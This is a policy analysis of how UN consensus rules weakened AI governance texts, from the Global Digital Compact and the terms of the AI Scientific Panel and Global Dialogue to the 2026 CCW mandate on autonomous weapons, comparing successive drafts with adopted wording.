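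The political scientist Diana Panke has studied how small states cope in negotiations, partly by interviewing diplomats. *A Concerted Effort* (Streif, 2013), a feature in the University of Freiburg's magazine uni'wissen, describes the main findings. Diplomats from large countries receive detailed instructions, including which compromises they may accept, and often have to check back with their ministries. Small ministries cannot work out a position on every resolution, so their diplomats often decide for themselves.

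That freedom lets a small delegation move quickly, but it may also make a diplomat with no AI specialist to consult rely on a group's advice. Panke found that small states do better if they choose a few priorities and form alliances. Large groups can bargain with their votes, while smaller groups rely on persuasion. A small state that made frontier AI one of its few priorities could therefore have some influence on a text, but it would have to neglect other subjects.

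Sponsorship of a draft is some evidence of a government's priorities before a vote, and it can be studied even when the text passes by consensus. Seabra and Mesquita (2022), in *Beyond roll-call voting*, recorded who sponsored 2,518 General Assembly drafts between 2009 and 2019 and when each state signed on. The Group of 77 sponsored 17% of all drafts but 75% of those in the Second Committee. Both shares exclude documents that named no state as a sponsor, which were common in the Second Committee.

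When the researchers linked states simply by how often they sponsored drafts together, they found the familiar division between North and South. They then gave more weight to drafts that a state had joined early and with few partners:

weight = priority ÷ number of final sponsors × 100

Priority is 3 for an original sponsor, 1 for a state that joined at the last opportunity, and 2 for a state that joined in between. The 2026 draft would have a weight of 60 for Russia and each of its four co-sponsors if all five had signed from the start. The American resolution of March 2024 had at least 121 sponsors, so its weight for a state that joined last would be at most 0.83. A long list of sponsors is therefore weak evidence of how much each of them cares.

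With these weights, the two blocs became four clusters. The largest had 85 members, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, the Pacific, Central America and the Caribbean. The second had 61, mostly Western. The third had 38, including Cuba, Venezuela and many states in the Middle East and North Africa. The smallest had ten, all Central Asian or other former Soviet states. These clusters come from one of several clustering algorithms and from data that predate the Assembly's AI resolutions. Still, this result and the vote on Russia's draft give reason to doubt that the Group of 77 will act as a single bloc on AI.

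Seabra and Mesquita also tested whether states follow a great power's lead. In their statistical model, states were generally less likely to sponsor a draft if the United States had sponsored it first. The effect was about half as large for NATO members and also weaker for states that depended heavily on American aid or trade. If this pattern holds for AI resolutions, which nobody has yet tested, safety texts could lose some sponsors besides the United States because of the change in the US position since 2024.

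### Is there a bloc behind frontier risk?

None of these groups makes frontier risk its main demand at the UN, though governments from most of them have acknowledged the danger elsewhere. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable systems (quoted in Natorski). The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. They have not since negotiated as a bloc in the Assembly, and the declaration did not commit any of them to limit or test a model.

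The European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom would be the most likely core of such a bloc, partly because they have relatively many officials working on AI. Together they have 34 votes, 95 short of two-thirds of the full membership. Most of those 95 would have to come from the Group of 77.

The group wants a say over a technology that a few companies and countries control, which could lead its members to support oversight of frontier developers. A country that can't test AI models itself would benefit if an international body tested them and shared the results. But the same governments may see limits on advanced AI as a way for the leading countries to keep their lead, especially if the limits come without access to the technology. China, a member with frontier developers of its own, could also object if the group tried to agree on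 a common position.

A text sponsored by a cross-regional group that included several African states would have a better chance than a European one, as the 2023 tax proposal suggests. The sponsors would have to include provisions on funding and access in the first draft, because Zambia abstained in 2026 over the cost of attending a meeting.

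## What did the Assembly's civilian AI texts lose between first draft and adoption?

The Assembly adopted its three main texts on civilian AI without a vote: the American resolution of March 2024 (78/265), the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the resolution of August 2025 on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue (79/325). The diplomats who led the talks on the Compact and on resolution 79/325 published most of their drafts. These show when provisions were added, weakened or removed, but not which governments were behind each change.

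### The American resolution

In the firmest sentence of resolution 78/265, the Assembly called on governments and others to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights, as UN News reported. In principle this could cover a model that endangers lives. But the Assembly did not define an undue risk or appoint anyone to identify one, so each government can decide for itself.

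Before the adoption, the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said she hoped the talks would serve as a model for discussions in other arenas, including on the military use of AI. This suggests that the United States meant to deal with military AI separately and did not lose the topic in the negotiations. Finding out what else changed would require the drafts the United States circulated to other delegations.

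The resolution did supply agreed language for the next two texts, the Compact's AI section and resolution 79/325, which both repeat its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". But states did not reuse "refrain from or cease" in either text, and they did not ask anyone to stop using an AI system.

### The Global Digital Compact

Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact. Digital Watch, an observatory of digital policy, reproduces their zero draft of April 2024 in *Global Digital Compact* and the first revision, from May, in *Global Digital Compact* (2024). The second revision, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), followed on 26 June, the third in July and the fourth in August. States adopted the final text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, on 22 September, after the plenary fight over the Pact for the Future. The table compares earlier wording with the adopted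 version.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Adopted wording | Kind of dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel's reports | "six-monthly reports" and "early warning" (zero draft) | Assessments, with no schedule or warnings | Powers and deadlines |
| The Panel's tasks | Common assessment methods and "mitigation measures" (first revision) | "promote scientific understanding" | Powers |
| Purpose of the Dialogue | "risk management and safety frameworks" (first revision) | None stated beyond "AI Governance" | Scope |
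| Common rules | "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management" (second revision) | "sharing best practices and promoting common understanding" | Scope |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | "commit to adhere to" (zero draft) | "taking into account" | Verb |
| Money | A fund with $100 million at launch (zero draft) | "innovative voluntary financing options" | Money |
| Military AI | Excluded in one clause, on safety standards (zero draft) | Excluded from the whole Compact | Scope |

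Early warning is the most relevant of these losses for frontier AI. The provision would have let the Panel alert governments at once, without waiting for its next report, if it found, for example, that a new model could help an untrained person make a pathogen. The first revision dropped this provision and the six-month schedule.

That revision also added provisions for the Panel to contribute to measures for reducing risks and for government officials responsible for AI safety to meet every year in an International Contact Group on AI Governance. Both provisions were gone by late June. A dialogue among member states replaced the contact group, and the adopted Compact opened it to companies, researchers and civil society. Such a broad meeting is less likely to agree on a testing method than a meeting of the officials who test models.

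References to safety standards and risk management lasted until the second revision. In the adopted Compact, governments promise only to share best practices and promote common understanding. They still call for AI standards that "uphold safety", but ask standards organisations to develop them.

In the first two versions, the Secretary-General would set up a Global Fund for AI with $100 million in voluntary contributions in 2025. The second revision kept the fund but dropped the amount. In the adopted text, states only asked the Secretary-General to develop options for funding AI capacity-building and submit them to the Assembly. The adjective for the UN's role in AI governance also changed with each version, from "central" to "vital", then "critical" and finally "important".

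The limit to non-military AI came to cover more of the Compact during drafting. In the second revision, states recognised efforts towards safe AI "in the non-military domain", and the introduction to the adopted Compact applies the same limit to every commitment. The zero draft and the first two revisions also had a passage linking the manipulation of information to risks for "international peace and security", which is not in the adopted text.

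None of the AI sections in these drafts mentions loss of human control of AI or AI help with mass-casualty weapons. The closest wording is a sentence recognising that emerging technologies create "new risks for humanity", some not yet fully known. It was in the zero draft and survived to adoption, perhaps because it commits nobody to any action.

Some provisions grew stronger. In the second revision, states added a promise to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight of AI systems", and it stayed in the adopted text. A principle on responsible technology at first covered only design, development and deployment, but the adopted version also covers evaluation, testing and decommissioning. The sponsors of a later clause on testing frontier models could therefore cite it as agreed language.

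Sweden and Zambia placed the third revision under silence in July. More than ten states and groups broke silence, including the United States, Russia, the European Union and the Group of 77, according to *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), a bulletin from DENIC, Germany's internet registry. The bulletin reported that, from a Western perspective, one fault of the chapters on AI, data and follow-up was that they proposed new institutions and processes. The fourth revision differed little from the third, and states broke silence again in late August, according to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024).

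These objections fit the timing of several losses, since the safety standards, the fund and the Dialogue's annual schedule all disappeared after the June revision. But the European Union was regulating AI at home, so Western governments may have objected to new UN bodies rather than to safety wording. The public could not follow this stage closely because the third revision, unlike the earlier versions, was still unpublished when states broke silence on it. Civil society groups complained about this in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024).

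### The terms of the Panel and the Dialogue

The Compact left the details of the Panel and the Dialogue to a later resolution, and Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on it. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, the two facilitators issued a paper of possible elements on 28 February 2025, a zero draft on 19 March, and revisions on 15 May, 4 June, 24 June and 17 July. They gave governments only until 1 p.m. the next day to object to the fourth revision, according to a letter from Chan Valverde (2025), one of the facilitators. That revision did not pass in that form. *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision, dated 1 August, and the Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August.

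The clause that determines what governments will negotiate after the Dialogue changed in every version in the table below. ICC (2025), a response from the International Chamber of Commerce, reproduces the operative paragraphs of the zero draft. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, summarizes the first revision in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The second, third and fourth revisions are all titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (United Nations, 2025).

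| Version | What governments would produce |
|---|---|
| Zero draft, March | Nothing; the co-chairs would write a summary |
| First revision, May | A declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, early June | A "substantive chapter" in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision, late June | A resolution on AI governance "to be adopted" before that review |
| Fourth revision, July | "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration" |
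| Adopted text, August | "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" |

The adopted clause improves on the zero draft because governments will at least try to agree on something, but the outcome it calls for has less formal status than the one in the third revision. None of these products would have been legally binding, but a resolution would have supplied agreed language. A set of common understandings has no settled form, so the co-chairs of the second Dialogue could satisfy the clause with a short paper. They may also fail to produce one, because the word "agree" lets a single government block it.

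CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reported that the proposed resolution had been contentious but did not name its opponents. Some groups outside government also preferred a Dialogue without negotiated texts. The Chamber of Commerce wanted the Dialogue's outcomes to be non-binding so that participants would not be "drawn into negotiations over wording". *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, urged governments to keep the Dialogue away from "purely state negotiated outcomes". These groups wanted an open discussion that governments did not dominate, but governments have to negotiate to make a commitment on frontier risks.

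The next table lists other changes. The adopted wording comes from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Subject | Earlier wording | Adopted wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies" (elements paper) | None | Weaker powers |
| What the Panel assesses | "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" (zero draft) | "opportunities, risks and impacts" | Narrower scope |
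| Research | "undertaking analysis" (zero draft) | "synthesizing and analysing existing research" | Weaker powers |
| Advice | No stated limit (zero draft) | "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Weaker powers |
| Staff | "operationalize a Secretariat" (zero draft) | Support "within existing resources and mandates" | Less money |
| First Dialogue | September 2025 (zero draft) | July 2026, after a launch meeting in 2025 | Later date |
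| Updates to the Assembly | One a year (second revision) | "up to twice a year" | Stronger powers |
| Conflicts of interest | "Encourages" disclosure (second revision) | "Requires" disclosure | Stronger verb |

The last two rows show states restoring provisions that had been weakened between drafts. The zero draft required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, a later draft only encouraged them to, and the final text required disclosure both before and after appointment.

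The Chamber of Commerce had asked for a clear statement that the Panel would not conduct new research, and the adopted wording limits the Panel to existing work. The Chamber also proposed deleting a reference to "model biases" and describing the Dialogue as a platform for "governments and all relevant stakeholders". Both changes appear in the final text, though the Chamber may not have caused them, since governments may have wanted them too. The Chamber also asked for references to intellectual property, but the adopted text contains none.

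The second revision added the ban on prescriptive advice, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted. The Panel may report how often a test fails to detect a dangerous capability, but it may not tell governments to require a better test. The restriction may reflect precedent as well as political resistance, because the UN's climate science panel describes its own reports in almost the same words. It can also help scientists, since governments have less reason to fight over a report that does not tell them what to do.

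The facilitators tightened the limit to civilian AI over three drafts. In the second revision, they only described the Compact as a non-military text. In the third, published on 24 June, they wrote that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. In the fourth, published on 17 July, they extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the adopted text kept that wording. The Panel can therefore study whether a commercial model would help someone make a biological weapon, but not how an army uses the same model to choose targets. Global Partners Digital warned that the limit could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses.

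The first revision also contained a Plenary on AI, a subsidiary body of the Assembly that would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and help choose its members. The Plenary would have given governments a permanent place to negotiate on AI, but the proposal lasted less than three weeks.

The Group of 77 and China said in June that they could not support the draft at that stage and asked for more help for developing countries in shaping their own AI policies. Later drafts moved closer to their position. In the second revision, the Dialogue's agenda item on capacity was just two words, "capacity gaps". It grew to 41 words in the adopted text, most of them copied from the Compact, and states added a separate paragraph on capacity-building. The item on safe, secure and trustworthy AI stayed at about ten words throughout.

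After the adoption, Iraq, speaking for the group, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility". According to the United Nations, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the bloc's priorities had been the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to everyone. The adopted text reflects both priorities.

Governments gained more power over appointments to the Panel. Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to lead the work, and the Assembly would have elected 40 advisers. The adopted resolution has a single panel of 40, whom the Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints. Iran insisted that the selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States" (Rahimi-Midani, 2025, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*).

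### The dispute over the Panel's members

It also gave opponents a chance to vote against the Panel. In February 2026 the Secretary-General presented 40 names, selected from more than 2,600 candidates, and the United States requested a recorded vote. Its delegate, Lauren Lovelace, accused the Dialogue as well as the Panel of overreach. She urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

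According to the Associated Press, Lovelace also said that the selection had not been transparent and that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

Under resolution 79/325, the Panel cannot prescribe policy, the Dialogue cannot adopt rules, and neither received new money from the UN budget, so the charge that the UN was trying to regulate AI does not fit the resolution well. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The Secretary-General had to publish the criteria in an open call for candidates, but the resolution does not require the UN to explain why it chose one expert over another.

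Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Spain, speaking for itself and Costa Rica, the sponsors of the 2025 resolution, then replied that AI creates an interdependence that "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". It defended international cooperation in general but did not answer the complaint about the selection. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, had already regretted the request for a vote. The United Kingdom supported the Panel but asked its members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

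Ukraine abstained over Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, saying that he had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The resolution requires candidates to disclose such conflicts, but it does not say who judges them or when a conflict disqualifies a candidate. The Assembly also voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject Neznamov without withholding support from the other 39.

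When the United States let the resolution pass in August 2025, the text already barred prescriptive advice, covered only civilian AI and banned new spending. Those concessions, whoever asked for them, did not secure lasting American support.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Its four themes were AI's opportunities and implications, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that all 193 member states took part alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The official record of the debate is a co-chairs' summary, as the resolution provides.

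Secretary-General Guterres called for a global system of AI governance and proposed a pledge on child safety. He also repeated a call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The European Union's representative stressed the need for independent science and warned of a race to the bottom.

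The main new product was the Panel's preliminary report. The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented it in Geneva a few days after its release. It covers seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety. The Panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents could handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. The Panel also found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

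The mandate had therefore not stopped the Panel from examining capabilities or frontier risks, even though states had removed the word "capabilities" and never named such risks in the resolution. Tanner and colleagues summarised a later policy discussion whose participants also counted biosecurity among the report's subjects. The Panel argued that it may be too late to act on a risk by the time the evidence is clear. The abandoned early-warning provision could have eased this problem.

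Bengio and Ressa chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The resolution left them little freedom to do otherwise, but their reasoning suggests they might have made the same choice without its bar on recommendations. The Panel plans a brief on how well different AI governance instruments work, which could help governments compare options without recommending one. Guterres drew the political conclusion himself when the report came out, saying "We can no longer say we did not know" and telling governments not to wait, according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

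Several participants in the later discussion thought the meeting had gone fairly well, and some saw it as the first real chance for developing countries' governments to influence global AI governance. Others found the debate abstract. Participants also noted that the Panel has a three-year term, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The Assembly may decide whether to continue both when it reviews the Compact.

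### Removed, or never proposed?

A provision may be missing from the adopted texts because nobody wanted it, in which case consensus did not remove it. The consultations before the Geneva meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, give some reason to take this explanation seriously. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

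The drafts mostly support this explanation for frontier-risk commitments. Neither the Compact's zero draft nor the zero draft of resolution 79/325 contained a duty to test, limit or report on frontier models, so negotiators had none to delete. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed "non-binding outputs" for the Dialogue before governments had a draft to negotiate.

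But the facilitators wrote that paper after two rounds of consultation with governments, and they may have left out whatever they expected someone to block. They could have drawn on the declaration from the 2023 British summit, which had already warned of catastrophic harm. If they held back because they expected objections, comparing the drafts will not show that effect of the consensus rule.

Drafters did propose the more modest safety provisions, so the explanation fails for those. An early-warning provision was dropped from the Compact between April and May 2024, and from the Panel's terms between February and March 2025. In the second case, governments discussed the elements paper at only one scheduled consultation before the zero draft came out without the provision. Safety standards, mitigation measures, the contact group of safety officials and the Plenary on AI also appeared in at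 least one draft and were later dropped.

Even so, a single reluctant government cannot explain changes that many others wanted, and a majority might have removed some of these provisions too. With the Group of 77 opposed, the June 2025 draft could well have failed in a vote. The states and groups that broke silence on the Compact represented most of the UN's membership, though they objected to different parts.

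The $100 million fund is more likely to have been lost because of consensus. Developing countries stood to gain from the fund and could probably have passed it by vote. But it depended on voluntary contributions, and donors who lost the vote could have refused to pay.

Under a clause in the June 2025 draft, governments would have prepared an Assembly resolution on AI governance before the review of the Global Digital Compact. The facilitators weakened the clause twice to reach consensus. A simple majority could have kept it, and many developing countries might have voted for it because they wanted governments to lead on AI. The work also needed little money. Even with the clause intact, though, the United States could have refused to take part in the talks.

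## What happened to rules on autonomous weapons under strict consensus?

The General Assembly could have put any of its civilian AI texts to a vote, so it is hard to tell how much consensus diluted them. In the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a single party can block a decision. The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, are also unusually well documented. The UN publishes automatic transcripts of many formal sittings, and journalists followed the wording of the final decision almost hour by hour in November 2026.

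### From expert meetings to a rolling text

The parties held informal expert meetings on these weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then created the expert group, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles added no legal duties, and going further was difficult. At one session, Russia and the United States objected even to calling human control a critical issue for discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*.

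In November 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group was not to prejudge the nature of that instrument, so it could draft the contents of a treaty without deciding whether there would be one. The parties negotiated this mandate behind closed doors because Russia had objected to observers taking part, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*.

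The chair of the group (GGE on LAWS), the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A party could therefore accept a sentence for two years and still demand its removal on the last night of the talks.

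Support for negotiating on the basis of this text grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states backed this in a joint statement, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) called a highlight of that session. The number passed 70 in March 2026, after a group of African states joined (Varella, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, 2026). By September it had reached 76, including 70 CCW parties (Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

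The CCW's only majority procedure allows 65 parties to demand a negotiating conference. Seventy parties were in favour, but they did not use that procedure in 2026. Instead, they asked the November Review Conference for a negotiating mandate, which required consensus.

### The expert group's last session

The group's last session under its mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the fourth morning, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft report and explained the changes, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

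The chair had already made cuts to win consensus. Some delegations objected to the word "shall" in one paragraph because it implied a treaty. Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The chair thought replacing "shall" with the softer "should" might weaken obligations states already had, so he deleted the whole paragraph and suggested that states could return to the issue in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The chair rewrote the next paragraph in the language of the Convention's preamble, which every party had already accepted.

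Most delegations that spoke before lunch were ready to accept the draft. South Korea said the group had reached its destination, and France and Canada could accept the text as it stood. Switzerland called it a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that any further deletion could endanger the package. Russia welcomed the draft as a step in the right direction but wanted more "fine-tuning". The US delegate thought the draft handled prohibitions and regulation well and called the remaining work "a technical exercise". The delegate thought the text had to state legal principles accurately and make clear which passages were not law.

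By the next day, the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, according to two diplomats cited in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The United States had also formally approached at least six countries for support, which one diplomat took as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus.

On the evening of Friday 4 September, the chair suspended the formal meeting and proposed to "stop the clock", a practice that lets a conference run past its deadline while officially remaining on its last day. The group adopted its report early on Saturday, although the official date is Friday.

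The Washington Post later reconstructed the final day from documents and three people familiar with the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the Post's report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, with the cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) quotes the Post's description of smaller delegations as "dizzied" by the pace of the changes.

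Every party had the same veto that night, but a veto is less useful to a delegation that cannot check new wording in time. A diplomat with no lawyer to consult had to either accept unfamiliar legal language or object and risk losing three years of work.

The table compares the text before the last changes with the adopted report, using the accounts of the Post, Human Rights Watch and the chair.

| Subject | Earlier text | Adopted report |
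|---|---|---|
| Performance | Weapons must work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner | Neither word; people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects |
| Explaining decisions | References to explainability and traceability | No such references |
| Targets identified by AI | Humans must review them before an attack | No specific duty; a general requirement of control and human judgement |
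| Ethics | Users must take ethical considerations into account | No such clause |
| Stages covered | References to design and development | No such references |
| Applicable law | International law in general | International humanitarian law |

Deleting the requirement for human review may matter most in practice. The earlier text would have required a person to look at each target the software proposed. A general requirement of control and judgement leaves each army to decide whether a commander's advance approval of an area and a time window is enough.

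The majority kept some important provisions in the report, including a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons for the purposes of the CCW, restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and measures on responsibility and accountability. The United States also conceded the requirement of control. In March it had refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations rejected as too weak.

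A change in word order may have made that concession easier. In 2025 delegations had been discussing "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Turkey and in den Bosch both later spoke of "control and human judgment", where "human" may apply only to judgment. Human Rights Watch still reads the passage as affirming that human control is required.

### Why the United States and Russia objected

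The United States argues that international humanitarian law already governs the use of autonomous weapons, so states need something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Le Poidevin reports that Russia, India and Turkey support this position, and that a senior diplomat thought the US position had hardened over the previous six months.

The objection also has a more technical side, because states belong to different treaties. If all of them agree in a report that they "must" do something, lawyers may later cite the report as evidence that the duty binds everyone. Turkey raised this concern just before the closed session, in a statement that the United Nations transcribed. It said it would join consensus only on the understanding that each "must" applied to a state within that state's existing obligations. It mentioned Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty protecting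 victims of war, to which it is not a party. The United States has not ratified that treaty either.

This concern is reasonable, but it can exclude almost any new safeguard. If states may write "must" only where a duty already exists, and some also refuse to add new duties, the text can only repeat current law. In March, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, had asked states to clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and to add measures for the problems these weapons raise. Pakistan argued that delegations should ask whether a safeguard met 21st-century challenges, not whether its wording already appeared in humanitarian law.

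Russia explained its position a week after the session, at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions. The delegate said autonomous weapons had big advantages and could do less harm in war, and that human control was important but each state should choose its form. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and thought taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

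The argument that autonomous weapons could reduce harm supports keeping a reliability requirement like the one Russia and the United States had removed. A ban could lead to more deaths if the banned weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians better than a frightened conscript does, but the weapon can do that only if it works reliably.

At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It still called the agreed elements a solid basis and wanted a mandate to negotiate, because it believed another round of deliberation would not settle the remaining disputes. The United Kingdom warmly welcomed the report and hoped to preserve the consensus. China supported developing rules within the Convention and wanted the next mandate to be acceptable to all parties.

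### The dispute over observers

Two proposals for a negotiating mandate were ready before the Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). His proposal scheduled the draft protocol a year later than the seven states' proposal did.

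Russia then sought to limit when and how observers could speak. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. In the week before the Review Conference, Russia demanded that observers speak only in one segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained, the president would have to stop the whole segment. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that two annual CCW meetings ended without adopting their agendas because of this dispute. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected to them, so it did not support all of Russia's obstruction.

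On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The parties went ahead informally, without the observers. Russia may have cared mainly about the EU's criticism, since it had made similar objections for years. The dispute used up time in a five-day conference and excluded the observers, who were the people most likely to publicise each concession.

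### From "protocol" to "instrument"

Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The table shows how the wording changed after that, mostly as Løvold reported it. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press and Politico also reported the final verb and the 2028 date.

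| Time | Wording of the task | Source of the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Opening proposal |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | United States and Russia |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | A compromise after their objections |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | A concession to both |
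| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | A further concession to both |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Russia |

By Thursday, delegations were also arguing about what a protocol would do. They had written into the mandate that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary", as the United States and Russia had argued in September.

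Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" had similar limits, and few people seemed to know what the term meant. The CCW is already a framework treaty for protocols on particular weapons, so a framework protocol might have been a second layer of general principles, with the restrictions left for later.

During the night the sponsors briefly returned to a plain "protocol". They then tried an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and finally dropped the presumption. France had called for a hybrid of this kind, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, according to Politico reporting cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two EU diplomats also told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules. Opposition to the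 word "protocol" therefore went beyond its two best-known opponents, and EU members disagreed among themselves about legal form.

The word "binding" disappeared from the proposed text at about 2:00 a.m. The text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", a phrase from the Convention's full title. Russia reportedly objected to both, and the sponsors had dropped them by 3:30. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30.

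The Russian head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Delegates suspected a two-level game, in which a negotiator points to limits set at home to win concessions abroad, but they could not check the claim before the conference ended. The delegation also had little reason to ask for new instructions, because the text moved closer to Russia's position every few hours.

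In Geneva, the deadline worked against the states that wanted strict rules, although a deadline can also help a chair win approval for a fairly strict text. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Strict consensus gave them a veto too, so any of them could have blocked the weak mandate. But the conference would then have failed and produced no new rules, which was acceptable to Russia but not to them.

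### What the majority received

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots said a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources". Afterwards it complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said the parties had put off the problem for two more years, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome.

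Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called it a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively, since Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year.

Comparing the new mandate with those of 2021 (United Nations, 2022) and 2023 gives some support to her reading.

| Year of decision | The expert group's task |
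|---|---|
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

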